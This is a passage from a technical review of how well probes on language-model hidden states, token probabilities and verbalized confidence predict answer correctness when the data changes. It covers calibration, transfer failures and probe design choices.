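| Stated confidence | 0.638 | 0.045 | 0.052 |

The probe is much better than stated confidence at finding the wrong answers, but its probabilities are far off. Stated confidence looks excellent because the model got 94.4% of these answers right and, as usual, stated high confidence. Assigning every answer a probability of 0.944 would have given a Brier score of 0.053, so stated confidence was almost no improvement on using the average accuracy.

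Xi and colleagues explain the probe's error by the rise in accuracy, from 73% on TriviaQA to 94%. That rise can account for only about a quarter of it. For a calibrated score, the gap between the average score of correct answers and that of incorrect ones is

1 − Brier / (π(1 − π))

On TriviaQA, the probe was almost perfectly calibrated and had a Brier score of 0.081, so its average scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by about 0.59. Since the overall average score was 0.73, correct answers must have averaged about 0.89 and incorrect ones about 0.30. If these two averages had stayed the same on MATH-500, the mean score would have been 0.86 and the ECE about 0.09.

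The probe's actual mean probability can't have been above 0.66. With so few wrong answers, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.056 to the ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The probe therefore gave correct mathematical answers an average probability of at most 0.70, compared with 0.89 for correct trivia answers. A shift in w·h would produce this pattern. Correcting only for the new accuracy would leave most of the error.

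The same calculation gives the opposite result for EntityQuestions, where accuracy fell to 27%. If the average scores of correct and incorrect answers had stayed the same, the ECE would have been about 0.19, but it was 0.014. The probe must have given lower scores to answers on the harder dataset, by about the right amount. Subtracting 2.0 from the log-odds, following the formula for a change in accuracy, would have made these accurate probabilities too low.

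*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies language models as judges, treats label shift and covariate shift as separate hypotheses to test. Label shift changes only the share of correct answers, so a probe needs the log-odds correction. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the chance of a correct answer for any given input, so a probe that has learned that chance accurately for the new inputs needs no correction. EntityQuestions fits covariate shift better than label shift, and MATH-500 fits neither.

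### All three readouts under the same shift

Few studies test the calibration of a probe, token probabilities and stated confidence on the same shifted data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using three open-weight models and seven datasets that cover factual questions, mathematics and general exams. All three confidence scores were based on the question alone. The probe was linear, and the token-probability measure, P(True), was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the model could answer correctly. The stated score was the model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly.

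Yang and colleagues don't grade one answer per question. They sample 100 and compare the confidence s with the share that are correct, μ:

capability Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (s_i − μ_i)²

If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a prediction of 0.7 has an error of 0. Its ordinary Brier score would average 0.21, because each single answer is either right or wrong. These errors are therefore lower than ordinary Brier scores, but by the same amount for every readout, so the difference doesn't affect which one does better.

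The next table counts how often the probe had a lower capability Brier score than each untrained readout.

| Probe's training data | Better than stated confidence | Better than P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 16 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 15 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| A dataset in another domain | 37 of 96 | 47 of 96 |

The probe loses its clear lead, doing worse than P(True) in slightly more than half of their comparisons and worse than stated confidence in about six in ten. Each untrained score is compared with several probes, so the comparisons overlap and small differences between the counts mean little.

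The averages combine very different results across models. On gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence beat the probe in all 32 comparisons where the probe came from another domain, but it also did so in five of the seven in-domain comparisons. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the probe beat stated confidence in 20 of the 32 cross-domain comparisons but beat P(True) in only 10. On Qwen3-8B, it beat stated confidence in 17 and P(True) in 23.

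The worst failures came from probes trained on datasets where the model's accuracy was very high or very low. gpt-oss-20b gets about 4% of SimpleQA-Verified and 96% of GSM8K right. The probe trained on SimpleQA had a Brier score of 0.853 on GSM8K, about as bad as always predicting 0.04. The GSM8K probe scored 0.863 on SimpleQA. A probe trained on TriviaQA, where the model is right 65% of the time, scored 0.027 on GSM8K and 0.089 on SimpleQA. Always predicting 0.65 would have scored at least 0.37 on SimpleQA, so this probe did assign lower probabilities to those harder questions.

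These counts compare the probe with untrained readouts that haven't been recalibrated. Recalibrating the readouts with isotonic regression, fitted on the probe's training data, cuts the probe's in-domain wins from 16 to 12 against stated confidence and from 21 to 14 against P(True). But a curve fitted on one dataset may not help on another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's sampled answers in place of correctness labels. Its version based on token probabilities is well calibrated on familiar data, but does worse than the raw token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changes.

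Token probabilities can also have a scale error that is similar across datasets. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned with human feedback was badly miscalibrated on lettered options. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on three evaluations.

### Separating the two losses

Splitting the Brier score into three parts helps to show whether a probe lost its ranking or only its scale:

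Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the mean squared gap between score and accuracy, so a high value is bad. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between groups of answers with different scores. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers. In the 100-answer example, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 before the change and 0.042 − 0.042 + 0.16 after it. Both add up to 0.16, but only the second includes a removable calibration error.

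*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) applied this split to five small Qwen2.5 models, without changing the data. The probe learned to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. On 842 questions, stated confidence and the probe had nearly the same ECE (0.033 and 0.034), but the probe had higher resolution (0.052, compared with 0.032 for stated confidence). Stated confidence had a low ECE because, after calibration, it stayed close to the average accuracy.

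In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both AUROC and ECE under shift for probes trained on 19 kinds of input. They found that better AUROC doesn't always come with better ECE. Even in-domain, the input with the best AUROC, an average of the hidden states over tokens and layers, ranked eighth for calibration, with an ECE of 0.23. This is probably partly because they stopped training when AUROC on validation data no longer improved, and AUROC ignores the scale of the probe's scores. Their comparison leaves out verbalized confidence and uses token probabilities as inputs to trained probes, so it can't show which of the three readouts stays best calibrated.

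### How much of the reversal concerns ranking

The evidence that token probabilities overtake probes on short answers is about ranking. Stacey and colleagues measured PRR in ProbeDrift, and the studies of code and question answering that agree with them measured AUROC. Recalibrating either readout with an increasing function would leave all of those results unchanged. The results can't show that MSP gives better probabilities, because MSP needs labelled data before anyone can use it as the probability that an answer is correct. Kyriakou and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration, and their probe trained on French ranked Japanese answers worse than sequence probability did but had a lower ECE.

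Stated confidence tends instead to beat the probe on ECE, as it did on MATH-500 and on the easy RewardBench comparisons. A developer could remove much of this advantage by using a sample of graded answers from the new data to correct the probe's scale. The same sample would not help a probe that has fallen behind MSP in ranking, unless the developer used it to retrain the probe.

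## Why does a probe fitted on one dataset fail on another?

A probe usually fails on new data because it has learned a direction in the hidden states that separates right from wrong answers in its training set, and that direction is different in other datasets. The hidden states mostly still contain the information about correctness. Probes also learn in part to recognise hard questions, which inflates their scores on familiar data and explains some of the drop. They may also rely on features that accompany correct answers without helping to produce them. Restricting a probe to features that the model uses has made it more robust on several tasks, but not consistently.

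### The information is still there

A probe can fail on a new dataset even when the hidden states contain information about whether the answers are correct. Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on each new dataset work. On Llama's TriviaQA answers, the probe trained on TriviaQA had a PRR of 0.74, while the one trained on three summarisation datasets had a PRR of 0.36. Both used the same hidden states, so the second probe missed much of the information in them.

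Projecting the hidden states onto two directions works as a heavily restricted linear probe. Partial least squares finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most closely with the grades. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting predictions and the grades on the test answers (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation).

| Test answers | Fitted on the same dataset | Fitted on nine other datasets | Fitted on summaries only |
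|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The last column comes from a single set of directions, because the summaries were the same each time. The directions tracked quality on those summaries, with a correlation of 0.55. They worked about half as well on SciQ and TriviaQA, and not at all on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions with long answers.

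More varied training data didn't always help. The directions fitted on nine other datasets correlated with the grades at 0.62 on their own training data, but at −0.07 on PubMedQA. Some of the 0.62 correlation may arise because the directions separate the nine datasets, and models do better on some than on others. Answers within PubMedQA also differ superficially, as Llama sometimes replies with only "yes" or "no" and gets a low grade. Stacey and colleagues found that separating these replies from the longer ones was not enough to rank the answers well.

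A probe's failure, even in-domain, doesn't prove that the information is missing. The in-domain probe was close to chance on gpt-oss-20b's verdicts about BigCodeBench programs, but the token probability did better, so the model's computation contained some usable information that the probe didn't extract.

### Each dataset has its own direction

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how far these directions differ. They ran three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pre-written texts, some factual and some containing a hallucination. The texts came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from two sets of conversations. For each dataset, they averaged the hidden states of the factual texts (μ₀) and of the hallucinated ones (μ₁), and took the difference:

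δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each text only by its position along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a regularised logistic regression on the whole hidden state. Most of what a linear probe can use therefore lies along the single direction δ, although δ accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states.

Lee and colleagues also removed δ from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499. This is weaker evidence for the importance of δ than the 0.834 result. Once the two groups have the same mean, a logistic regression fits its training data best with every weight at zero, so detection would fall to chance however the rest of the signal was arranged.

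The account makes a prediction about transfer. Suppose a probe uses δ_A from dataset A to score texts from dataset B. The gap between B's group means along that direction is ‖δ_B‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ_A and δ_B. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, then

AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2)

Here d is the distance between B's group means in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Lee and colleagues found an average d of about 1.5. With that value, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.86 when the two directions are identical, close to the measured 0.834. It gives 0.82 when the cosine between them is 0.85, and 0.55, barely better than chance, when the cosine is 0.12.

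Probe directions fitted on different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12. When TruthfulQA was split into two halves with different question categories, the directions for the halves had a cosine of 0.85. The cosine between two datasets' directions also correlated with how well a probe fitted on one did on the other without retraining, at 0.86. However, that correlation is based on six transfers between three datasets. Each pair of datasets has the same cosine whichever one the probe was fitted on, so the six points have only three distinct cosines.

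It is less clear why the directions differ. Lee and colleagues argue that each dataset contains its own type of hallucination, and that the high cosine similarity between directions from the two halves of TruthfulQA is evidence that the differences are not just an artefact of how each dataset was made. But both halves share a prompt format and a way of writing false answers, so an artefact of either would also make their directions similar. A stronger test would compare datasets that contain the same type of error but come from different sources.

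If the directions differ this much, a probe needs graded answers from the new dataset. With 500 graded answers, probes on Mistral-7B averaged 0.703 across the six transfers, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully in-domain. That is less than half of the in-domain advantage over chance, though Lee and colleagues describe it as a rapid recovery.

The explanation must also fit cases where a probe transfers well. Xi and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on TriviaQA and 0.91 on EntityQuestions. If a probe trained on EntityQuestions would also have reached 0.95 there, the formula implies a cosine of about 0.8 between the two probes' directions. That is plausible for two sets of short factual questions, and similar to the cosine within TruthfulQA.

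Lee and colleagues' measurements apply to texts that the model did not write. When they applied a direction fitted on pre-written TruthfulQA answers to ones Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had generated, the AUROC fell from 0.943 to 0.477. The directions for the two sets of answers had a cosine similarity of −0.095. A probe trained on prepared true and false statements may therefore fail on a model's own answers, even when the questions are the same.

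### What training adds

If each dataset has its own direction, training a probe should help on that dataset and do little elsewhere. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tested this with a score that works both with and without training. It uses attention heads, the parts of a language model that decide how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. A head gives these tokens weights p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1, and the spread of the weights is

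spread = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

The spread is 0 if all the attention weight is on one token and 0.75 if four tokens share it equally. Ostmeier and colleagues expected wide spreads to accompany wrong answers, because further training would still change those attention patterns easily. One version of their method used no graded answers. It averaged the spread over all heads and tokens and treated a high average as a sign of error. The trained version used logistic regression to give each head its own weight.

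Across five models and five datasets, the plain average had an AUROC of 0.736. A probe trained on the same kind of data as the test set scored 0.141 higher, but one trained on a different dataset scored only 0.001 higher. Each probe had learned which heads were useful on its training set, and this barely helped on other datasets.

A hidden state has no equivalent default, because researchers don't know in advance which direction should mean "correct". An untrained average of the hidden state had an AUROC of only 0.597. After training, the hidden-state probe performed about as well in-domain as the attention probe, with an AUROC of 0.868 compared with 0.867. Outside the training domain, its AUROC fell by 0.299, while the attention probe's fell by 0.131.

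The size of the hidden-state loss is uncertain, however. Subtracting the loss of 0.299 from 0.868 leaves 0.569, but Ostmeier and colleagues also report an average AUROC of 0.739 for the transferred hidden-state probe. The averages may cover different datasets, since two of the five were used only for out-of-domain tests. The transferred probe would outperform the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which scored 0.646, at 0.739 but not at 0.569.

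### Recognising hard questions

Some of what a probe learns is about the question rather than the answer. This raises its pooled AUROC, which also compares answers to different questions. A within-question AUROC removes this effect by comparing only answers to the same question, so it leaves out questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

Pooled and within-question AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the probe orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Counting ties as half, its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Its within-question AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all answers to the same question the same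 score.

Pooled figures almost entirely reflect comparisons between different questions. Xi and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 questions per dataset. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B got about 7,300 of the 10,000 answers right, which makes about 19.7 million pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Each question can contribute at most 25 pairs of its own, so at most 0.13% of the pairs compare answers to the same question.

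The probe's within-question AUROC was 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B and 0.65 for Qwen3-14B. Both are 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled figures, depending on the dataset, and the probe did no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. When Xi and colleagues used the probe to pick the best of up to 32 answers, it did about as well as taking the most common one. In many of the remaining cases, neither method chose a correct answer even though the model had produced one.

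The probe also does badly on consistent errors. Xi and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions where the model gave the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe gave these answers an average confidence of 0.67.

A probe can fail on a new dataset if it has learned to recognise hard questions and the signs of difficulty change. The hallucination detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues tested, for example, got much of their in-domain score from recognising one error-prone task. A probe could similarly learn that questions about obscure people are hard, but this would not help it separate right answers from wrong ones in a dataset where every question is about an obscure person.

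Results on code suggest that relying on problem difficulty is not the main cause of failure, because difficulty was the signal that transferred best in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. A probe predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's programs would pass their tests had an AUROC of 0.688 on BigCodeBench when trained on that benchmark, and 0.656 when trained on LiveCodeBench. The researchers attribute these scores mainly to the probe recognising problems on which the model tends to fail.

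The methods were less robust at telling good programs from bad ones for the same problem. On gpt-oss-20b, the trained methods had within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 in-domain, but no method exceeded 0.64 after a change of programming language. This drop suggests that changed signs of difficulty are not the only reason probes fail, since programs for the same problem share its difficulty.

### Features that stop being useful

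A probe can use any feature of the hidden state that correlates with correct answers in its training data, but that feature may not predict correctness on another dataset. The code study's other task, predicting whether a model's verdict is right, is an example.

The study's figures for pass rates, acceptance rates and balanced accuracy imply that Qwen3-Coder's No answers were right about 74% of the time on BigCodeBench, and its Yes answers 46%. On LiveCodeBench, No and Yes were almost equally reliable, at 74% and 76%. A rule that ranks every No as more reliable than every Yes would have an AUROC of about 0.61 on BigCodeBench and 0.48 on LiveCodeBench. The probe trained on BigCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.639 and 0.516, respectively. It may have learned little more than this rule, although the match is approximate because the reliability figures come from one of the study's three data splits.

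In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) propose predicting a model's success from the features it uses to solve the task. They argue that these features should remain good signs of success when superficial details change, while incidental features may not. To use this method, they first have to find which parts of a hidden state the model uses.

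### Finding the features a model uses

The method is the interchange intervention, which the code study compares to debugging. A programmer can pause a program, replace one variable's value with its value from another run, and let the program continue. If the output changes as expected, that variable controls the output.

One of Huang and colleagues' tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A model can solve it by checking that the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. In a base prompt, for example, an item costs 5 dollars and the limits are 3 and 8, so the answer is yes. In a second prompt, called the source, the item costs 9 dollars and the answer is no. The researchers run both prompts and copy one part of the source's hidden state into the base's hidden state. If that part records whether the price is below the upper limit, the model should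 now answer no to the base prompt.

The copying follows the formula

h_new = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying the difference by RRᵀ keeps only the part along those directions, so the rest of the base's hidden state is unchanged. The researchers learn R from many pairs of prompts, choosing the directions that most often produce the expected answer. Interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs that give the expected answer.

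They then use these directions in two ways to predict whether an answer is correct. One is counterfactual simulation, where the new question is the source. They copy its component along these directions into several base prompts that the model already answers correctly, and measure how often the model gives the expected answers. If the model has computed the relevant fact clearly, the copied component should produce the expected answer in most of the base prompts. This takes one extra run per base prompt.

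Value probing needs no extra runs. A linear classifier predicts the variable's value, such as whether the price is below the limit, from the same component. The confidence score is the probability of the most likely value, so a hidden state near the boundary between two values gets a low score. Unlike an ordinary probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

### Five tasks under ten shifts

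Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides PriceTag, they used four tasks: IOI (completing a sentence with the correct one of two names), RAVEL (facts about named entities), MMLU (exam questions) and UnlearnHP (instruction following). Each shift kept the task the same but changed the wording, language or format. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

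The table compares an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt with two token-probability scores, one using the first few tokens of the reply and the other using only the tokens that contain the answer. All figures except the accuracies are AUROC.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Ordinary probe | Token probability, first tokens | Token probability, answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
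| PriceTag, currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.544 |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 96% → 80% | 0.840 | 0.777 | 0.771 |
| IOI, language | 98% → 83% | 0.607 | 0.767 | 0.709 |
| IOI, rephrased prompt | 98% → 71% | 0.444 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| RAVEL, language | 90% → 86% | 0.808 | 0.874 | 0.908 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.858 | 0.693 | 0.739 |
| MMLU, option symbols | 65% → 60% | 0.784 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
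| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.694 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.830 | 0.626 | 0.931 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.648 | 0.739 | 0.491 |

The ordinary probe outperforms both token scores in three settings: typing errors, different examples and new option symbols. It does worse than both in four, including the two IOI shifts. In the other three, the result depends on which tokens the researchers score. On the longer UnlearnHP prompts, that choice alone changes the AUROC of token probability from 0.626 to 0.931.

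Token probabilities also became less reliable when the inputs changed. On IOI, the first-token score dropped from 0.935 to 0.767 in another language and to 0.650 after rephrasing. Averaged over the tasks, though, the probe lost more, and its in-domain lead disappeared. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.71, while the first-token score's fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten shifted settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 13.84% over earlier methods. Its AUROC was 0.856 on PriceTag's new currency format, compared with 0.627 for the ordinary probe, and 0.997 on IOI in another language, compared with 0.607.

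A more direct test of the features keeps the probe type and the grades the same. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary correctness probe on the components the model uses, its average AUROC was 0.90 in-domain and 0.78 after the shifts. A probe trained on the remaining background features scored 0.73 and 0.68. The background features were much less informative in-domain, but they lost less under shift. Features can therefore be stable without contributing to the answer, and training a probe on the components the model uses does not remove the effect of a shift.

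The method also depends on knowing how the model solves the task. Researchers can write down the steps for comparing prices, but no single procedure covers a mixture of exam questions on law and algebra. On MMLU, Huang and colleagues found the component at the last token of the prompt, the same position the ordinary probe used, and the two probes matched each other's AUROC under both shifts. None of these shifts involved an unrelated dataset or task, which is where probe performance drops most in ProbeDrift.

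### A mixed result on code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* applied the same methods to verdicts on programs. It looked for six directions in the hidden state that control whether a model answers Yes or No. On Qwen3-Coder, the value probe was the restricted probe that kept an AUROC of 0.73 after a change of programming language, and counterfactual simulation did equally well. The value probe's lead over the better of the ordinary probe and token probability averaged 0.042 across language pairs (95% interval ±0.021).

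This gain depended on the six learned directions, since value probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in the new languages. The learned directions mainly helped to identify problems on which the model was a poor judge. When the study compared only verdicts on programs for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder scored about 0.62. Copying the component into other prompts gave no significant improvement over reading it with the value probe.

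The advantage did not extend to every kind of shift. When fitted on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the value probe scored 0.695 and the ordinary probe 0.516. The value probe's score treats a clear Yes and a clear No alike, so it could not learn to rate No answers as more reliable than Yes answers, which may be why it transferred better. In the other direction, the value probe scored 0.485, worse than token probability at 0.552. When the task was to predict whether the program itself would pass its tests, neither causal method beat the best alternative after a change of language.

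On gpt-oss-20b, neither method was significantly ahead after a change of language. The results there also suggest that a component can determine which verdict the model gives without containing much information about whether that verdict is right. In some layers, copying the learned component changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but value probes on those layers had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 in the new languages, no better than probes on random directions.

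## Which choices in building a probe decide how much it loses?

A probe loses the least performance under distribution shift when it uses a middle layer, averages the hidden states over the whole answer and is trained on reliable grades. Compressing the model's internal signals into a few numbers can also reduce the loss, though it somewhat lowers in-domain performance. The size of the probe and the number of training examples matter less. Several of these choices make little difference in-domain, so a developer who tests only on in-domain data can easily miss their effects.

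### Layer, tokens and architecture

Stacey and colleagues tested design choices one at a time on a smaller version of ProbeDrift, with SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA as test sets. Their standard probe is a small neural network that uses the middle layer's hidden states, averaged over the answer's tokens. The table shows the probe's PRR after each change, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Probe | Trained in-domain | Trained on nine other datasets | Trained on summaries only |
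|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Last answer token only | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| One random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| One more layer in the probe | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since the standard probe's PRR had a standard deviation of 0.03 with nine other datasets and 0.05 with summaries over five runs on Llama. MSP averages about 0.4 on the same answers, below the standard probe in-domain but above every version in the table after a shift.

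The choice of layer matters most. Averaged over the two shifts, the PRR is 0.27 for the middle layer and 0.06 for the last, although the in-domain gap is only 0.06. When Stacey and colleagues repeated the test on six models, moving from the middle layer to the last lowered the average PRR from 0.59 to 0.55 in-domain and from 0.20 to 0.05 after a change of task. The best layer varies by model. On Qwen2.5-3B, a layer eight layers past the middle scored 0.20 after a change of task, compared with 0.03 for the middle layer.

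Probes on early layers are also fragile, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows one reason. The paper trained linear probes to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A feature that tracks whether the city and country belong together would produce this result, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

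A probe's performance also depends on which tokens it uses. In-domain, using a random answer token or the last prompt token is clearly worse than averaging over tokens, as the standard probe does. A probe on the last answer token does as well as the standard probe in-domain and with nine other training datasets, but much worse when it is trained only on summaries. The six-model averages show the same pattern. Both probes score 0.27 after a change of dataset, but after a change of task the standard probe scores 0.20 and the last-token probe 0.08. A random answer token also does better than the last one after a change of task, perhaps because the last token's hidden state depends heavily on how answers in a particular task end.

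The table also explains an apparent conflict about linear probes. Stacey and colleagues report that they can be less robust, while Srey and colleagues recommend them because larger probes generally transfer worse. The weak linear probes in ProbeDrift use a closed-form solution, which finds the weights with the smallest squared error in one step. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 activations and the training set has only 1,800 examples, so such a probe can fit every training grade exactly, including the mistakes. Gradient descent approaches the solution gradually and probably stops before it has fitted all these mistakes. The linear probe trained by gradient descent is about as robust as the neural network, and Srey and colleagues trained all their probes this way.

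Larger probes can generalize worse when there is little training data. Srey and colleagues trained two probes on 128 factual claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B, then tested them on other biographies and on eight sets of texts about other subjects, such as films and inventions. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC on biographies from 0.724 to 0.737 but lowered the average on the other eight sets from 0.608 to 0.572. ProbeDrift, which used 1,800 training examples, found no such drop. In both studies, extra capacity brought little benefit under shift.

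### What the probe uses as input

A probe can use inputs other than raw hidden states. Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input on seven datasets, grouped by answer format into short answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. A change of task here means a change of answer format. The in-domain AUROCs below are averages over five models, while the transfer AUROCs come from Qwen3-8B alone, so small differences between the columns are not reliable.

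| Probe's input | In-domain | Another dataset, same task | Another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
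| Mean token probability | 0.572 | 0.585 | 0.571 |

The lookback ratio measures, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the prompt rather than to the answer so far. It is the best probe input when the test data is another dataset of the same task, but it is close to chance on a different task. Hidden states also lose most of their advantage when the task changes. Internal Variance performs worse at first but hardly drops.

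Internal Variance consists of just three numbers. One is the entropy of the token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. The other two measure how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The simpler of these, circular variance, takes the answer's average hidden state v_l at each of the n layers, scales it to length 1 and averages the results:

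circular variance = 1 − ‖ (1/n) · Σ_l v_l / ‖v_l‖ ‖

The circular variance is 0 when all the layers' vectors point the same way, because their average then has length 1. It approaches 1 when the vectors point in many directions and partly cancel. The third number, based on the covariance between layers, also rises as the layers differ more. A linear probe on these inputs has only three weights, so it has little capacity to learn a direction that works on only one dataset.

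Compressing a probe's input too far can make it unstable across datasets. A linear probe with a single input can learn only whether high values indicate correct or incorrect answers, and choosing the wrong direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. Srey and colleagues found that probes on single measures of layer variation, when trained on different datasets, sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The covariance measure alone averaged 0.529 in-domain but 0.661 on another task, and they attribute such odd gains to this instability.

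Learning the wrong sign may also help explain why token probabilities can do well without training but poorly as inputs to a probe. MSP isn't trained, so a higher probability always counts as evidence of a correct answer. A probe trained on entropy alone averaged 0.421 on another task, which is below chance, as would happen if it often learned the wrong sign.

Stacey and colleagues found token probabilities to be weak as the only input to a probe, whereas Srey and colleagues list the ten highest probabilities among the robust inputs. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because on another task the ten probabilities have an AUROC of only 0.588, less than a fifth of the way from chance to perfect and below the averaged hidden states. They drop less than hidden states mainly because they start lower. The different shifts might also help explain the different conclusions. ProbeDrift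 moves probes from summaries to short answers, which changes answer length far more than a move from multiple choice to trivia. The choice of metric can't explain them, since PRR and AUROC both measure ranking.

The evidence for using Internal Variance instead of hidden states is also incomplete. Srey and colleagues did not test a probe on one middle layer alone, the most robust choice in ProbeDrift. The two hidden-state probes in the table use either the last layer or an average that weights early and late layers equally, so some of their loss may come from the choice of layer rather than from the use of hidden states. A third probe received every layer's hidden state separately and could learn how much weight to give each, but it scored only 0.611 on another task. On a second model, Gemma-3-12B, hidden states again lost much of their advantage, but the ranking of the inputs changed substantially.

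### Grades and prompts

Stacey and colleagues normally train their probes on AlignScore's grades, but they also tried training on GPT-5's. When GPT-5 also graded the test answers, the PRR for Llama's short answers rose modestly, from 0.61 to 0.72 after a change of dataset and from 0.51 to 0.55 after a change of task. The choice of grader made a much bigger difference on PubMedQA, the long-answer test set.

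| Grader in training | Grader in testing | In-domain | Nine other datasets | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 grades the test, training the probe on GPT-5's grades raises the PRR from 0.06 to 0.46 after a change of task, but makes no difference with nine other datasets. These are single runs on one test set, although a gain of 0.40 is unlikely to be due to chance. When AlignScore provides the grades for both training and testing, none of the layers, tokens or architectures that Stacey and colleagues tried raised the average PRR on PubMedQA above 0.01 after a change of dataset.

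In the third row, a probe that predicts GPT-5's grades well in-domain is slightly worse than random at predicting AlignScore's, which shows how much the two graders disagree. One likely cause is the bare "yes" and "no" answers, which AlignScore marks down and GPT-5 may accept. Stacey and colleagues didn't check the PubMedQA grades against human judgements. On news summaries, GPT-5 agreed with a human better than AlignScore did (0.52 against 0.32), but far from perfectly.

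Srey and colleagues also got the best results by training probes on a language model's grades, in their case Gemini's. They used Gemini's grades in testing too, which favours those probes. Still, Gemini agreed with a human on 94% of SciQ answers, while AlignScore agreed on only 60%. This seems to contradict Stacey and colleagues, who found high agreement between AlignScore and a human on the same dataset. The difference is probably due to the cut-off. Srey and colleagues counted an answer as correct if AlignScore gave it more than 0.5, whereas Stacey and colleagues checked only whether AlignScore and the human ranked two answers in the same order. AlignScore can rank answers well even if 0.5 is the wrong cut-off. ProbeDrift's probes avoid this problem because they are trained on the raw score.

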